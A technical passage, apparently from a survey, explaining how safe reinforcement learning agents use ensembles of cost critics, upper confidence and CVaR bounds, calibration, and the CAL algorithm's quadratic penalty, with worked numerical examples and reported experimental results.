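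Many algorithms use shared pessimistic targets, partly because they counteract the selection bias in learned estimates. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that sharing the target is a mistake, because a shared target meant to be pessimistic can end up optimistic. They work with reward, where pessimism means subtracting the standard deviation, but the same argument applies to cost if one adds it instead.

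Their proof uses infinitely wide networks. Let δ be the difference from the average that remains in a critic after it has fitted one round of targets. Later rounds carry this difference back through the data. A matrix M = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … describes the process, where C contains the influence of each training target on the prediction for each next state and action. The final safety margins are

independent targets: √( E[ (Mδ)² ] )

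shared targets: M · √( E[ δ² ] )

With independent targets, the algorithm carries the differences back first and then measures their spread, which cannot be negative. With shared targets, it measures the spread at each point and then carries the result back, which can produce a negative value because M can contain negative numbers. The line's prediction also has a negative coefficient. At x = 5 the prediction is 5y₁ − 4y₀, so raising the measurement at x = 0 lowers it.

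Suppose, for example, that the margin at one state depends on its own difference, with a weight of 1, and on the difference at another state, with a weight of −0.5. The two differences are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Independent targets give a margin of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, but shared targets give 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, which makes the cautious cost estimate lower than the ordinary one. If the second weight were +0.5, shared targets would give a margin of 3 and be more cautious than independent ones. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on how the network generalises.

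Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily the problem arises with random data and linear models. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those that did not meet a stability condition. In 221 of the remaining simulations, the shared target produced a margin with the wrong sign for at least one state and action.

They also looked at the pattern of disagreement in a one-dimensional world. The states range from −1 to 1, a policy always moves 0.1 to the right, and the agent earns a reward near the right-hand end. They removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33 and trained 64 small networks. The value should be fairly certain to the right of the gap but uncertain to the left, even where data are plentiful, because the policy must cross the gap from there. Independent targets produced this pattern. Shared targets also gave a lower bound close to the independent one here, so the flaw does not show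 up in every task.

The pattern also depended on the networks' scaling. With the scaling that the proof assumes, the disagreement became very small as the networks grew wider. A different scaling, which lets wide networks learn features from the data, preserved the disagreement. The theory therefore explains the danger of shared targets better than it predicts the size of σ in practice.

The difference was considerable in larger experiments. Ghasemipour and colleagues built the MSG algorithm, which uses independent targets and trains the policy on the mean minus several standard deviations. They tested it on fixed datasets of a simulated four-legged robot wandering through a maze, from which the agent has to learn a route between two corners. MSG scored 73 and 71 out of 100 on the two datasets for the large maze, while the best earlier method they cite scored 40 and 48. Versions with shared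 targets, which differ from MSG in two lines of code, failed completely on the maze tasks.

The results for running robots are less clear. The main text reports that, with four critics, the version that shares the lowest prediction performed about as well as MSG, but the appendix reports that it did much worse. With 64 critics, its performance dropped on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same. These comparisons used only two random seeds for the shared-target versions. In most settings, MSG also had an extra term that discourages actions outside the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this term necessary when the data covered a narrow range of behaviour, because the critics then had too little information about bad actions to make useful predictions. A cost critic trained only on safe driving could have the same difficulty.

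Independent targets can also make the individual critics less accurate. *RE-SAC* (2026), a study motivated by bus fleet control, compared critics' predictions with the returns from 50 test episodes. A version that shared the lowest prediction had the smallest error in three of four environments, while a version with more independent targets had more diverse but somewhat less accurate critics. The evidence is thin because the error analysis of the shared version covers only one seed. The analysis also counted only the critic closest to the true return in each state, which an agent could not identify in advance.

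### How an ensemble loses its diversity

When all critics learn from one target, they can minimise their error by making identical predictions. Chenreddy and Delage note this for their own method, which replaces the separate critics with a learned distribution of values. Without regularisation, such as early stopping or a prior, the distribution can collapse to a single number. This is desirable on frequently visited data, but it becomes a problem when the collapse spreads to actions that the agent has never tried.

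In the algorithm of Kanazawa and colleagues, each critic predicts a set of quantiles, and the target for each quantile is the average of all critics' predictions for it. Every critic therefore gets the same target, and their disagreement fades for any state and action that the agent samples often. Kanazawa and colleagues want this, because they use disagreement as a sign of novelty to guide exploration. For a cost critic it is a limitation, because a familiar road that leads to unexplored ground would have a low σ.

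Shared layers also reduce diversity, as Osband and colleagues acknowledged when they gave their ten heads a common base to save computation. If the base produces the same features for a new kind of hazard as for open floor, each head will give both the same estimate.

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared separate networks with three more efficient designs. In a multi-head ensemble, the critics share every layer except the last. A MIMO network takes several copies of the input and returns several predictions. In a batch ensemble, the members share the main weights, and each member rescales them with its own small set of numbers. The table shows training speed relative to a single critic.

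| Design | 4 critics | 64 critics |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Batch ensembles performed best of the three on the running tasks. But in the mazes, all three were very unreliable and failed with most settings, whether they had 4 or 64 members. Saving resources this way therefore reduced performance on the tasks where the ensemble mattered most.

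### How many critics are enough?

With few critics, σ is a rough estimate. If the predictions are normally distributed, the σ from four critics has a standard error of about 40%. This falls to 24% with ten critics and 9% with 64. Adding critics does not reduce an error that all of them share.

The benefit of a larger ensemble depends on the task. Osband and colleagues found that a few heads gave most of the gain on Breakout. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw no clear difference between 4 and 64 critics on the running tasks. On the large mazes, going from 4 to 64 raised the scores from 47 to 73 and from 58 to 71, and made the results less sensitive to other settings. The maze data are more varied, and the agent has to combine pieces of many routes.

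A single network may be able to replace the ensemble. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, give the network a problem to which they already know the answer. They take a fixed random network g and define an artificial reward

r_g = g(s,a) − γ · g(s′,a′)

With this reward, the correct value of every state and action is g(s,a). A second network, u, learns these values from the same data an ordinary critic would use, and the uncertainty is the squared error (u − g)². Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that a difference of this kind disturbs value learning when it is mixed with real rewards, but here it is the only reward.

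The method's uncertainty estimate for an action also includes uncertainty about later steps. Suppose the policy will take an untried action in the next state, where u is 3 above g. With γ = 0.9, the error for the current action is 2.7, the same as with independent targets. Random network distillation, an older method that this one builds on, measures only how unfamiliar the current input is.

Zanger and colleagues prove that the squared error matches the variance of an ensemble for infinitely wide networks. They tested the method on grid-world tasks, where the agent had to learn from fixed data and reject tasks it couldn't perform. The method did about as well as large ensembles with much less computation. But an exact substitute for an ensemble has the same faults, including a scale that depends on how the designer initialises the network.

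### Testing whether disagreement tracks error

In a simulator, researchers can check σ against the same measured costs they use to find a critic's bias, as long as some test episodes start from unfamiliar states and actions. They can test whether predictions with higher σ have larger errors, and whether the average error falls when they keep only the predictions with low σ.

For example, five predictions might have σ of 0.2, 0.4, 1, 2 and 3, and errors of 0.3, 0.1, 1.5, 4 and 1.1, respectively. The rank correlation between σ and error, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.6. The average error is 1.4 for all five predictions and 0.63 for the three with the lowest σ. This σ is useful, though the prediction with the largest error does not have the highest σ.

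Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole. They labelled states as familiar or unfamiliar according to how often the policy visited them. They measured how well σ separated the two groups and how strongly it correlated with the error in the estimated value. Their split critic did better on both measures than one that mixed the random prior into its targets, at every length scale they tried. The two measures can give different results because a value estimate may be right in an unfamiliar state and wrong in a familiar one.

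Disagreement can be a poor guide to prediction error, and the clearest evidence of this comes from world models, a field close to critic ensembles. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks that predict what an agent will observe next. Disagreement ranked the prediction errors fairly well when the actions came from a policy for the task (correlation 0.678), but barely at all when the actions were random (0.027). The ranking got worse when either the starting situation or the later actions were less like the training data. Combining disagreement with a separate measure of closeness to that data improved the ranking.

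These numbers come from ensembles of five world models, so they may not hold for critics or for larger ensembles. Zanger and colleagues state that disagreement among independently trained critics correlates well with their true errors. Still, the result for random actions is worrying, because a safe agent needs σ most when it is far from its data. A single correlation over mostly familiar states would hide such a failure, so a good test reports familiar and unfamiliar actions separately. For cost, it should also separate underestimates from overestimates and include the actions the policy prefers, since the policy tends to choose actions whose cost is underestimated.

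None of these tests checks the scale of σ. Dividing every σ by ten would not change how the predictions rank by reliability, but it would shrink the margin that an agent adds to its cost estimate to a tenth. The estimate could then be far too low.

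## From disagreement to an upper bound on cost

Suppose five critics predict that an action will have a future cost of 6, 8, 7, 12 and 7, and the cost limit is 10. The average prediction is below the limit, but one critic's prediction is above it. An upper confidence bound (UCB) combines the average and the disagreement into one number that the agent can compare with the limit. For CAL, Wu and colleagues define it as

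UCB(s,a) = μ(s,a) + k · σ(s,a)

μ(s,a) = (1/E) · Σ Q_i(s,a)

σ(s,a) = √( (1/E) · Σ (Q_i(s,a) − μ(s,a))² )

where Q_i is the prediction of critic i, E is the number of critics and k is the caution coefficient.

In the example, μ is 8. The predictions differ from it by −2, 0, −1, 4 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 22, so σ = √(22/5) ≈ 2.10. If the agent refuses every action with a bound above the limit, its decision depends on k:

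| k | Bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.05 | allowed |
| 1 | 10.10 | refused |
| 2 | 12.20 | refused |

For an action that the robot has taken many times, the same critics might predict 8.0, 7.9, 8.1, 8.0 and 8.0. The average is again 8, but σ is only about 0.06. Even with k = 2 the bound is 8.13, so the agent allows the action.

Without the critic that predicts 12, μ would be 7 and σ 0.71, and the bound for k = 1 would fall from 10.10 to 7.71. Low predictions can raise the margin just as much, because the formula treats any disagreement as a sign that the average may be too low. Predictions of 10, 8, 9, 4 and 9 also have an average of 8 and a σ of 2.10, so with k = 1 the agent refuses this action too, although no critic predicts a cost above the limit.

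### Taking the largest prediction

Some algorithms use the largest of the critics' predictions instead. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) do this in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* to reduce the risk of underestimating future cost. With two critics, the larger prediction equals μ + σ, so both rules give the same result. For example, if the predictions are 7 and 13, μ is 10 and σ is 3, so both rules give 13.

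With more critics, the largest prediction tends to be further above the average, because an extreme prediction becomes more likely. The table shows the average margin above the mean, in units of the true standard deviation of a single prediction, when the predictions are independent and normally distributed.

| Critics | Largest prediction | μ + σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
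| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.99 |

The margin of μ + σ also grows a little, since the σ of a small ensemble is too low on average, but it levels off at 1, while the margin of the largest prediction has no ceiling. A designer who uses the largest prediction and goes from two critics to ten to get a better estimate therefore also makes the agent much more cautious. The UCB formula lets the designer change the number of critics and the caution almost independently. Wu and colleagues found that larger ensembles generally led to lower costs in CAL, though performance was not very sensitive to ensemble size. The benefit was clearer on a hard car-driving task than on two easier tasks.

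The largest of E predictions is at most √(E−1) · σ above the average. For five critics this limit is 2σ, so a bound with k = 2 is always at least as cautious as the largest prediction. In the first example, the bound is 12.20 and the largest prediction is 12.

### Caution about random costs

The UCB bounds the expected cost, so it adds almost nothing for randomness that the critics have measured well. If the robot with the loose wheel skids on one sharp turn in ten, and a skid has a cost of 10, the bound approaches the expected cost of 1 as the critics come to agree, but the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst tenth of outcomes stays at 10.

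Worst-Case SAC, a version of Soft Actor-Critic by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, places the limit on CVaR instead of the expected cost. The designer chooses the fraction α of worst outcomes that counts. With α = 1 the method uses the ordinary expected cost, and smaller values make it more cautious. The simpler of its two versions assumes that the total cost is normally distributed, which gives

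CVaR_α = Q_c(s,a) + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α) · √V(s,a)

Here V is the variance of the future cost, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in front of √V is 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. One network learns the mean Q_c and another learns V, each from its own training target.

Like the UCB, the formula adds a multiple of a standard deviation to a mean. But its standard deviation, √V, measures how much the cost varies from one episode to the next, while the UCB's σ measures how much the critics' predictions of the average cost differ. As the robot repeats the sharp turn, √V stays at 3 while σ approaches zero. For an action that the robot has never tried, a single network may wrongly predict both a low mean and a low variance, and Worst-Case SAC has no second set of predictions that could reveal the error.

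The normal approximation can also be inaccurate. For the sharp turn, it underestimates CVaR at α = 0.1, giving 6.3 instead of 10, and overestimates it at α = 0.5, giving 3.4 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues therefore built another version in which the network learns the quantiles of the cost. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm samples quantiles from the worst fraction α and averages them.

They compared the versions on a toy problem about spies, in which riskier missions bring more information (reward) but leave more traces (cost). When every spy completed 100 missions, the total cost was close to normally distributed, and both versions kept the CVaR below the limit with α = 0.1. In a variant, spies who had gained too little information after five missions retired early, which gave the distribution of total cost two peaks. The quantile version still stayed within the limit at every α, but the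 normal version exceeded it when α was below about 0.7, where the settings are more cautious.

### Bounding each quantile

An ensemble of quantile critics can take both kinds of uncertainty into account. ORAC, the algorithm of McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, computes a bound for each quantile across the critics and then averages the bounds for the worst quantiles. It subtracts the margin, because it uses the bound for exploration. A cautious agent would add it:

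bound_j = μ_j + k · σ_j

UCB_α = average of bound_j over the worst fraction α of the quantiles

where μ_j and σ_j are the average and the standard deviation of the critics' predictions for quantile j. The table shows an example with two critics, four equally likely cost levels and k = 1.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Critic 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 32 |
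| Average (μ_j) | 0 | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| Disagreement (σ_j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Bound | 0 | 4 | 10 | 32 |

The average of all the predictions is 9.25. Counting only the worst half of the outcomes raises the estimate to (8 + 26)/2 = 17, and adding the margin for disagreement raises it to (10 + 32)/2 = 21. If more data brought the critics into agreement on the average values, the bound would fall from 21 to 17. The remaining difference between 17 and 9.25 comes from randomness, so it would persist. The designer can set α according to how much rare accidents matter, and k according to how much to trust the critics.

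The order of the two steps changes the bound. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) computes the CVaR of each critic first, then the mean and spread across critics. In the example, the two CVaRs are 15 and 19. Their mean is again 17, but their spread is only 2, so the bound is 19 instead of 21. Critic 1 is higher at one of the two worst quantiles and critic 2 at the other, so part of their disagreement cancels out. Bounding each quantile first prevents this cancellation, and the result is never lower.

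Li and colleagues add another form of pessimism. Their algorithm pools the quantiles of all the cost critics, sorts them and drops the lowest from the training target. If it dropped the two zeros in the example, the average would rise from 9.25 to 12.3. This corrects for underestimation whether or not the critics disagree. If both critics predicted 0, 2, 10 and 20, dropping the zeros would still raise the average from 8 to 10.7.

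A CVaR estimate in the policy's objective does not ensure that the worst episodes are safe. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with a penalty on the average CVaR from three quantile critics and tested each policy for 100 episodes. They called a policy safe if its ten most costly episodes had an average cost of at most 25. All the policies met this standard on three of four running tasks, but the method never met it on the four navigation tasks. On one navigation task, where the robot has to push an object, the average cost was 20 across all episodes and 204 across the worst tenth.

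This is a limited test of CVaR because λ was fixed for each task and did not rise when costs were too high. Penalising the mean cost instead also produced safe policies on the two running tasks where it was tested, so CVaR was not necessary for safety there. In navigation, safe episodes with a high return were rare or absent, and the other constraint methods tested also failed.

### Sets of plausible costs

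All these bounds treat each action separately, but a critic's errors for different actions may be related. Suppose a hazard is either to the left or to the right of the robot. One critic predicts a cost of 4 for turning left and 12 for turning right, and the other predicts the reverse. If the policy turns each way half the time, both critics predict an average cost of 8. But taking the larger prediction for each action and then averaging gives 12, as if there were a hazard on both sides, which neither critic predicts.

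Chenreddy and Delage address this problem with Epistemic Robust SAC, which works with sets of plausible values. They apply it to reward in offline learning, where it finds the lowest expected reward in the set. For cost, one would look for the highest:

max over q in U(s): Σ π(a|s) · q(a)

The vector q contains one cost for every action, and U(s) is the set of vectors that the agent considers plausible. They compare three shapes:

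- A *box* allows every action to take its worst predicted value at the same time. For reward, this is equivalent to SAC-N, an earlier method that takes the smallest prediction of N critics. In the example, the cautious cost is 12.
- A *convex hull* contains the critics' vectors and all their weighted averages. The worst case is then always the prediction of a single critic for the whole policy, which is 8 in the example.
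- An *ellipsoid* is centred on the average vector, and its shape comes from how the critics' predictions vary together.

The ellipsoid leads back to the UCB. With the sign reversed for cost, the worst case is

Σ π(a|s) · μ(s,a) + Υ · √(πᵀ Σ_Q π)

where Σ_Q is the covariance matrix of the critics' predictions and Υ is the radius of the ellipsoid. The square root is the standard deviation, across critics, of the policy's average cost in that state. This is therefore a UCB for the policy as a whole, with Υ in the place of k. In the hazard example the standard deviation is zero, so the ellipsoid also gives 8.

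The more precise shapes helped most when data were scarce. RiverSwim is a small problem in which an agent swims against a current. With ten transitions per state, and on a scale where the best policy scores 100, the box scored 47, the hull 58, an ellipsoid that covered all the critics 55, and one that covered 90% of them 60. With a thousand transitions per state, all four scored 99 or 100. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the box scored 69 with the smallest dataset and the 90% ellipsoid scored 97. Chenreddy and Delage suggest that the smaller ellipsoid did better because it left out outlying critics.

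These scores measure reward, so they do not show how well such sets would enforce a cost limit. The method also requires a finite list of actions, which a robot with continuous steering does not have. The 90% is the share of critics inside the ellipsoid, not the probability that the true values are inside it.

### Where the bound enters

An algorithm can use a cautious estimate when it updates the policy, adjusts λ, checks an action or forms a training target. CAL uses the bound to update the policy and adjust λ. Worst-Case SAC uses its CVaR for the same two purposes and trains its critic on ordinary targets.

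In the policy objective Q_r − λQ_c, the bound replaces the average predicted cost as Q_c, which steers the policy away from actions whose cost is uncertain. The unfamiliar and familiar actions from the beginning of the section both have an average predicted cost of 8. With k = 1 and λ = 0.5, their penalties are 5.05 and 4.03, so the policy prefers the unfamiliar action only if its predicted reward is at least 1.02 higher.

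In the multiplier update, the algorithm compares the limit with the bound instead of the average prediction. If the policy always takes the unfamiliar action, the bound is 10.10 and λ rises, even though the average prediction is below the limit. If it takes each action half the time, the average bound is 9.08 and λ falls. A Lagrangian method can therefore allow an action whose bound is above the limit. If only the multiplier update uses the bound, a higher λ increases the penalty per unit of cost equally for both actions, so it doesn't particularly discourage the unfamiliar one.

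The multiplier λ can be updated without a critic. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a quantile critic to estimate CVaR, but updates λ using the CVaR of the costs in actual episodes. This keeps the critic's errors out of the update. But λ then rises only after the agent has incurred the costs, whereas an upper bound on cost can raise it beforehand.

*Action check.* The agent can also compare the bound for each proposed action with the episode's remaining budget. If the limit is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 3, the remaining budget is 7, and even the familiar action's bound of 8.06 exceeds it. Kwon and colleagues use such a check on a policy whose parameters no longer change.

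*Training target.* If the bound replaces the next-state prediction in the target, the critic learns

y = c + γ · (μ(s′,a′) + k · σ(s′,a′))

The margin then builds up in the same way as the estimation errors it is meant to correct. If kσ were 1 at every step, the total addition could grow to 99 at γ = 0.99, and an agent with a cost limit of 10 would reject almost every action, even where there are no hazards. In practice the total is smaller, since episodes end and σ falls as data accumulate. Still, a k that is moderate for a single decision can be extreme when used in a target.

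Using a bound in the target can also count the same uncertainty twice. In the earlier example with independent targets, next-state predictions of 7 and 13 led to targets of 7.3 and 12.7, so with k = 1 the bound at the current state is already 12.7. If the algorithm also adds the disagreement of 3 to both next-state predictions, the targets become 10 and 15.4, and the bound rises to 15.4. A designer can avoid this by adding the disagreement only when the agent makes a decision.

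Many algorithms still use pessimistic targets to counteract selection bias. Epistemic Robust SAC, for example, uses its worst case in both the targets and the policy update. But how cautious the final estimates are then depends on γ, episode length and how the network generalises, so the designer can't determine it from k alone.

### Why the bound has no guaranteed coverage

A bound's coverage is how often it is at least as high as the true expected cost. If the ensemble's errors were normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, coverage would be 69% for k = 0.5, 84% for k = 1 and 98% for k = 2. Without the assumption of normality, k = 2 would guarantee only 80%. For deep critics, even the mean and standard deviation of the errors are unknown, because the critics can share an error and the scale of σ depends partly on their initial weights. Proofs of coverage exist for some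 bounds based on visit counts, but they don't apply to kσ from a deep ensemble.

Selection lowers the coverage further. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost, and each bound independently has a 2.3% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low is about 21%. In all of those cases, a policy that picks the action with the lowest bound picks one whose bound is too low, so the coverage for the chosen action is 79% instead of 98%. The bound has the same selection bias as an ordinary cost estimate, but starts from a higher level.

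Wu and colleagues compared CAL's bound with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes during training. On Hopper, a one-legged running robot, the bound was too high at first and gradually approached the measured cost. On the navigation task PointButton2, the bound did not exceed the measured cost early in training, when the robot knows least about its surroundings. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. When nearly all the recorded costs are zero, critics can agree on a prediction that is too low, and multiplying their small disagreement by k does little to correct it. Li and colleagues likewise warn that their method for limiting costs during exploration is not effective while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

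A guarantee would require a condition on the critics themselves, and Kwon and colleagues state one for their action check. They define the safety margin as the remaining budget minus the largest predicted cost, and prove that

next margin ≥ current margin − Bellman error − model error

The next margin uses the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost. The model error comes from the network that predicts the next state. The Bellman error is the amount by which the current prediction falls short of the cost just incurred plus the lowest prediction for the next step. For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the prediction is 9.05, so the margin is 0.95. If the robot then incurs a cost of 1 and the lowest prediction for the next step is 8.6, the original prediction should have been at least 9.6. The Bellman error is therefore 0.55, and the margin shrinks to 0.4.

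If both errors were zero until the end of the episode, and the agent always took the candidate with the lowest prediction, its total cost could not exceed the first prediction. Taking the largest of several predictions makes an underestimate less likely but does not rule it out. Kwon and colleagues therefore treat the margin as a sign of risk and do not claim that it guarantees an action is safe.

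### Measuring coverage

In a simulator, researchers can measure coverage much as they measure a critic's bias. They run the frozen policy many times from each test state and action, average the discounted costs, and count how often the bound is at least as high as this average.

The averaging is important because the bound applies to the expected cost. For the robot with the loose wheel, a bound of 1.2 is correct because the expected cost is 1, even though one turn in ten costs 10. The average also needs enough runs, since with a standard deviation of 3, even 100 runs leave a standard error of 0.3. Testing a bound on CVaR means comparing it with the average of the worst runs, and 100 runs provide only ten of these at α = 0.1.

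The test must also use the same discounting as the critic because, as Tetteh and Fleming stress, a critic's estimate is not interchangeable with an episode's undiscounted total.

Overall coverage can hide important failures. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test pairs are familiar, and the bound covers 98% of those but only 40% of the 50 unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is still about 95%. The comparison by Wu and colleagues is even coarser, because the average bound can exceed the average cost even when many individual bounds are too low.

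Outside a simulator, nobody can reset the robot to the same state a hundred times, so it usually gets one outcome per situation, and only for the actions it takes. Measuring the bound's coverage for a dangerous action would require taking that action.

### What calibration can repair

Calibration uses measured costs to choose k. For each test pair, one computes how many units of disagreement the measured average C lies above the critics' average:

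z = (C − μ) / σ

If 95% of these ratios are at most 3.4, then k = 3.4 gives 95% coverage on the test set. This k can correct a σ that is too small by the same factor everywhere, for instance because the critics' initial weights were too similar. If the critics always underestimate the cost by about the same amount, the designer can also add that amount to μ.

No choice of k can correct for a σ that is small where the critics' estimate is wrong. Suppose the critics predict a cost of 8 for an action, with a σ of 0.06, but the true cost is 12. For the bound to reach 12, k would have to be about 67. That k would raise the bound for the unfamiliar action in the first example, whose σ is 2.10, to about 149. The agent would then refuse nearly every action on which the critics disagree at all.

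Calibration also relies on future cases resembling the test cases. Conformal methods can guarantee average coverage when both come from the same distribution, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy, and each new policy favors actions with low bounds. A bound calibrated on data from a robot on open floors may have excellent coverage there and none in a stairwell. Recalibrating it for the stairwell would require the robot to collect cost data there, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

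## Training a policy against the upper bound

Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL) trains a policy against an upper bound on cost and adds a penalty that steadies the policy near the cost limit. Wu and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2024. Several newer methods reuse parts of CAL or have been compared with it.

### One round of training

CAL builds on Soft Actor-Critic. On most tasks, it makes 20 rounds of updates after each step in the environment, each with a new random batch from the replay buffer:

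1. *Policy.* The cost critics predict the cost of the current policy's actions, and the algorithm computes the bound μ + kσ. It shifts the policy towards actions with a high predicted reward and a low bound. For the reward, it uses the lower of two critics' predictions.
2. *Cost critics.* Each critic i learns towards its own target, c + γ · Q_i⁻(s′,a′), where Q_i⁻ is a copy of that critic that changes more slowly.
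3. *Reward critics.* Both learn towards one target, which uses the lower of their predictions for the next state.
4. *Multiplier.* The algorithm updates λ as in the ordinary Lagrangian method, but compares the limit d with the average bound over the batch.
5. *Copies.* Each slow copy moves a small part of the way towards its critic.

The cost targets contain no margin, so margins do not build up from state to state. The targets are also independent, so σ still reflects uncertainty about later costs.

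### Why the bound rules out some safe policies

If the bound is at least as high as the true cost, every policy that keeps the bound within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. CAL also excludes some safe policies, because their bound exceeds the limit even though their true cost does not.

The robot can cut across a hazard or drive around it, with a cost limit of 5. The short cut has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, and the detour has a reward of 8 and a cost of 4. Suppose the critics' averages are correct, and σ is 2 for the short cut and 0.4 for the detour. The table shows how often the robot may take the short cut.

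| k | Bound, short cut | Bound, detour | Largest share of short cuts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 25% | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4.2 | 17% | 8.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.4 | 11% | 8.21 |
| 2 | 12 | 4.8 | 3% | 8.06 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.2 | none allowed | – |

With k = 3, even the detour's upper bound is over the limit, so no policy satisfies the constraint and λ keeps rising. With k = 1, if more data halved both values of σ, the robot could take the short cut 17% of the time instead of 11%. The lost reward is therefore temporary if the robot collects the data that reduce σ.

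### The quadratic penalty

A policy trained against the bound can still oscillate around the limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) attributes this partly to λ falling once the policy is within the limit. In the example, with no uncertainty, the best policy switches abruptly from one route to the other at λ = 0.5.

CAL therefore uses the augmented Lagrangian method, an older technique from constrained optimisation. Let U be the policy's average bound. The policy maximises

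E[Q_r] − λ(U − d) − (ρ/2)(U − d)²

as long as U is above d − λ/ρ. Below that point it maximises reward alone. The positive number ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues write it as c, which is also their symbol for the cost of a step.

With the extra term, the best policy in the example can be a mixture. If ρ = 1 and λ = 0.4, it takes the shortcut 27.5% of the time and has a cost of 5.1. As λ rises towards 0.5, this share falls smoothly to 25% and the cost to 5. Wu and colleagues call the effect local policy convexification, because the penalty gives the objective a single rounded peak near the limit.

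In the policy update, the penalty amounts to replacing λ with an effective weight on cost:

max{0, λ − ρ(d − U)}

Suppose that ρ = 10, λ = 0.4 and d = 5. If U is 5.1, the effective weight is 1.4. An ordinary Lagrangian method with a step size of 0.1 would need a hundred updates to raise λ from 0.4 to 1.4 if U stayed at 5.1. If U is 4.98, the weight is 0.2, and if U is 4.96 or below, the weight is zero.

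The penalty also corrects for a λ that has become too high. After a long run of violations, λ might be 20. Once U has dropped to 4, the effective weight is only 10, so the policy gives up less reward to push the cost down further. The weight reaches zero at U = 3. *CSPO* notes that the penalty is therefore active before the policy crosses the limit. It also warns that in deep reinforcement learning the method can make λ grow too fast and cause oscillations of its own, so ρ often needs careful tuning for each task.

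Some evidence for the penalty comes from outside CAL. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) compared the ordinary and augmented Lagrangian methods for policies that generate actions with a diffusion model. The augmented version had a steadier λ and reached the safety threshold sooner.

### What Wu and colleagues prove

Wu and colleagues prove that the penalty does not move the local optima of the problem. They assume that λ is positive at any optimum on the limit, and that the objective curves so that the optimum is a true peak among the policies on the limit.

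They also prove that training settles down near such an optimum. They define an energy, which adds the squared speed at which the policy changes to half the squared speed at which λ changes. If ρ is large enough, this energy falls steadily once the policy is close to the optimum, so the policy and λ make smaller and smaller changes. (One equation in the printed proof gives the change in λ the wrong sign, but the argument works with the sign that the algorithm uses.)

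This second proof treats training as continuous motion with exact gradients. It also assumes that the bound changes only when the policy does, whereas in practice the critics keep learning, which changes the bound even if the policy stays the same. The proof does not establish how large ρ must be or how close the policy has to start, and it applies to poor local optima as well as good ones. Both results concern a limit on the bound, so neither limits the true cost if the bound is too low.

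The rest of Wu and colleagues' case for CAL is unproven. They reason that a steadier policy collects more of its data near the local optimum, which brings the critics' predictions there closer together. As σ shrinks, the bound moves closer to the average prediction, so the policy can use more of the cost limit and earn more reward.

On Hopper and PointButton2, the two tasks for which it was plotted, σ fell towards zero during training. But the curves are for CAL alone, and σ would normally fall as data accumulate even without the penalty, so the curves do not show how much of the fall the penalty caused.

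### CAL on simulated robots

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on nine tasks with six random seeds each. Five were Safety Gym tasks in which a robot presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding obstacles. In the other four, simulated bodies had to run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with speed as the cost and a limit of half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million steps.

Wu and colleagues trained CAL for 100,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the task. They report that, in that range, it clearly outperformed three other off-policy methods: Worst-Case SAC; a version of SAC-Lag that adjusts λ with a feedback controller; and CVPO, which splits the policy update into two simpler problems.

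CAL was also compared with five on-policy methods trained for five million steps. Its reward was comparable to the best of theirs on each task, though IPO earned more on several Safety Gym tasks. None of the five stayed within the cost limit on every task. CAL needed ten to fifty times fewer steps, which may be its main advantage for a robot that can do damage while it learns.

The off-policy comparison gives CAL some advantage because the other methods mostly made fewer updates per step. However, when Wu and colleagues gave those methods extra updates on two tasks, they did not become safer.

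#### Tests of the separate parts

Wu and colleagues tried caution levels of k = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on three tasks. Higher values generally lowered both training and test costs, but too high a value also lowered reward. With k = 0, which leaves only the quadratic penalty and the average of the critics, the policy committed many more violations, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 it never settled within the limit.

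On the same tasks, they tested penalty strengths ρ of 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the penalty, performance oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and safety. Stronger penalties reduced the oscillation but slowed the growth of reward.

On Hopper and PointButton2, CAL at k = 0.5 had fewer violations during training than the versions with the bound but no penalty, even the one with k = 2. A designer whose agent keeps breaking the limit may therefore gain more from steadying the policy than from raising k.

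The number of critics mattered less. Wu and colleagues tried ensembles of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the larger ones helped mainly on CarButton2, the difficult driving task.

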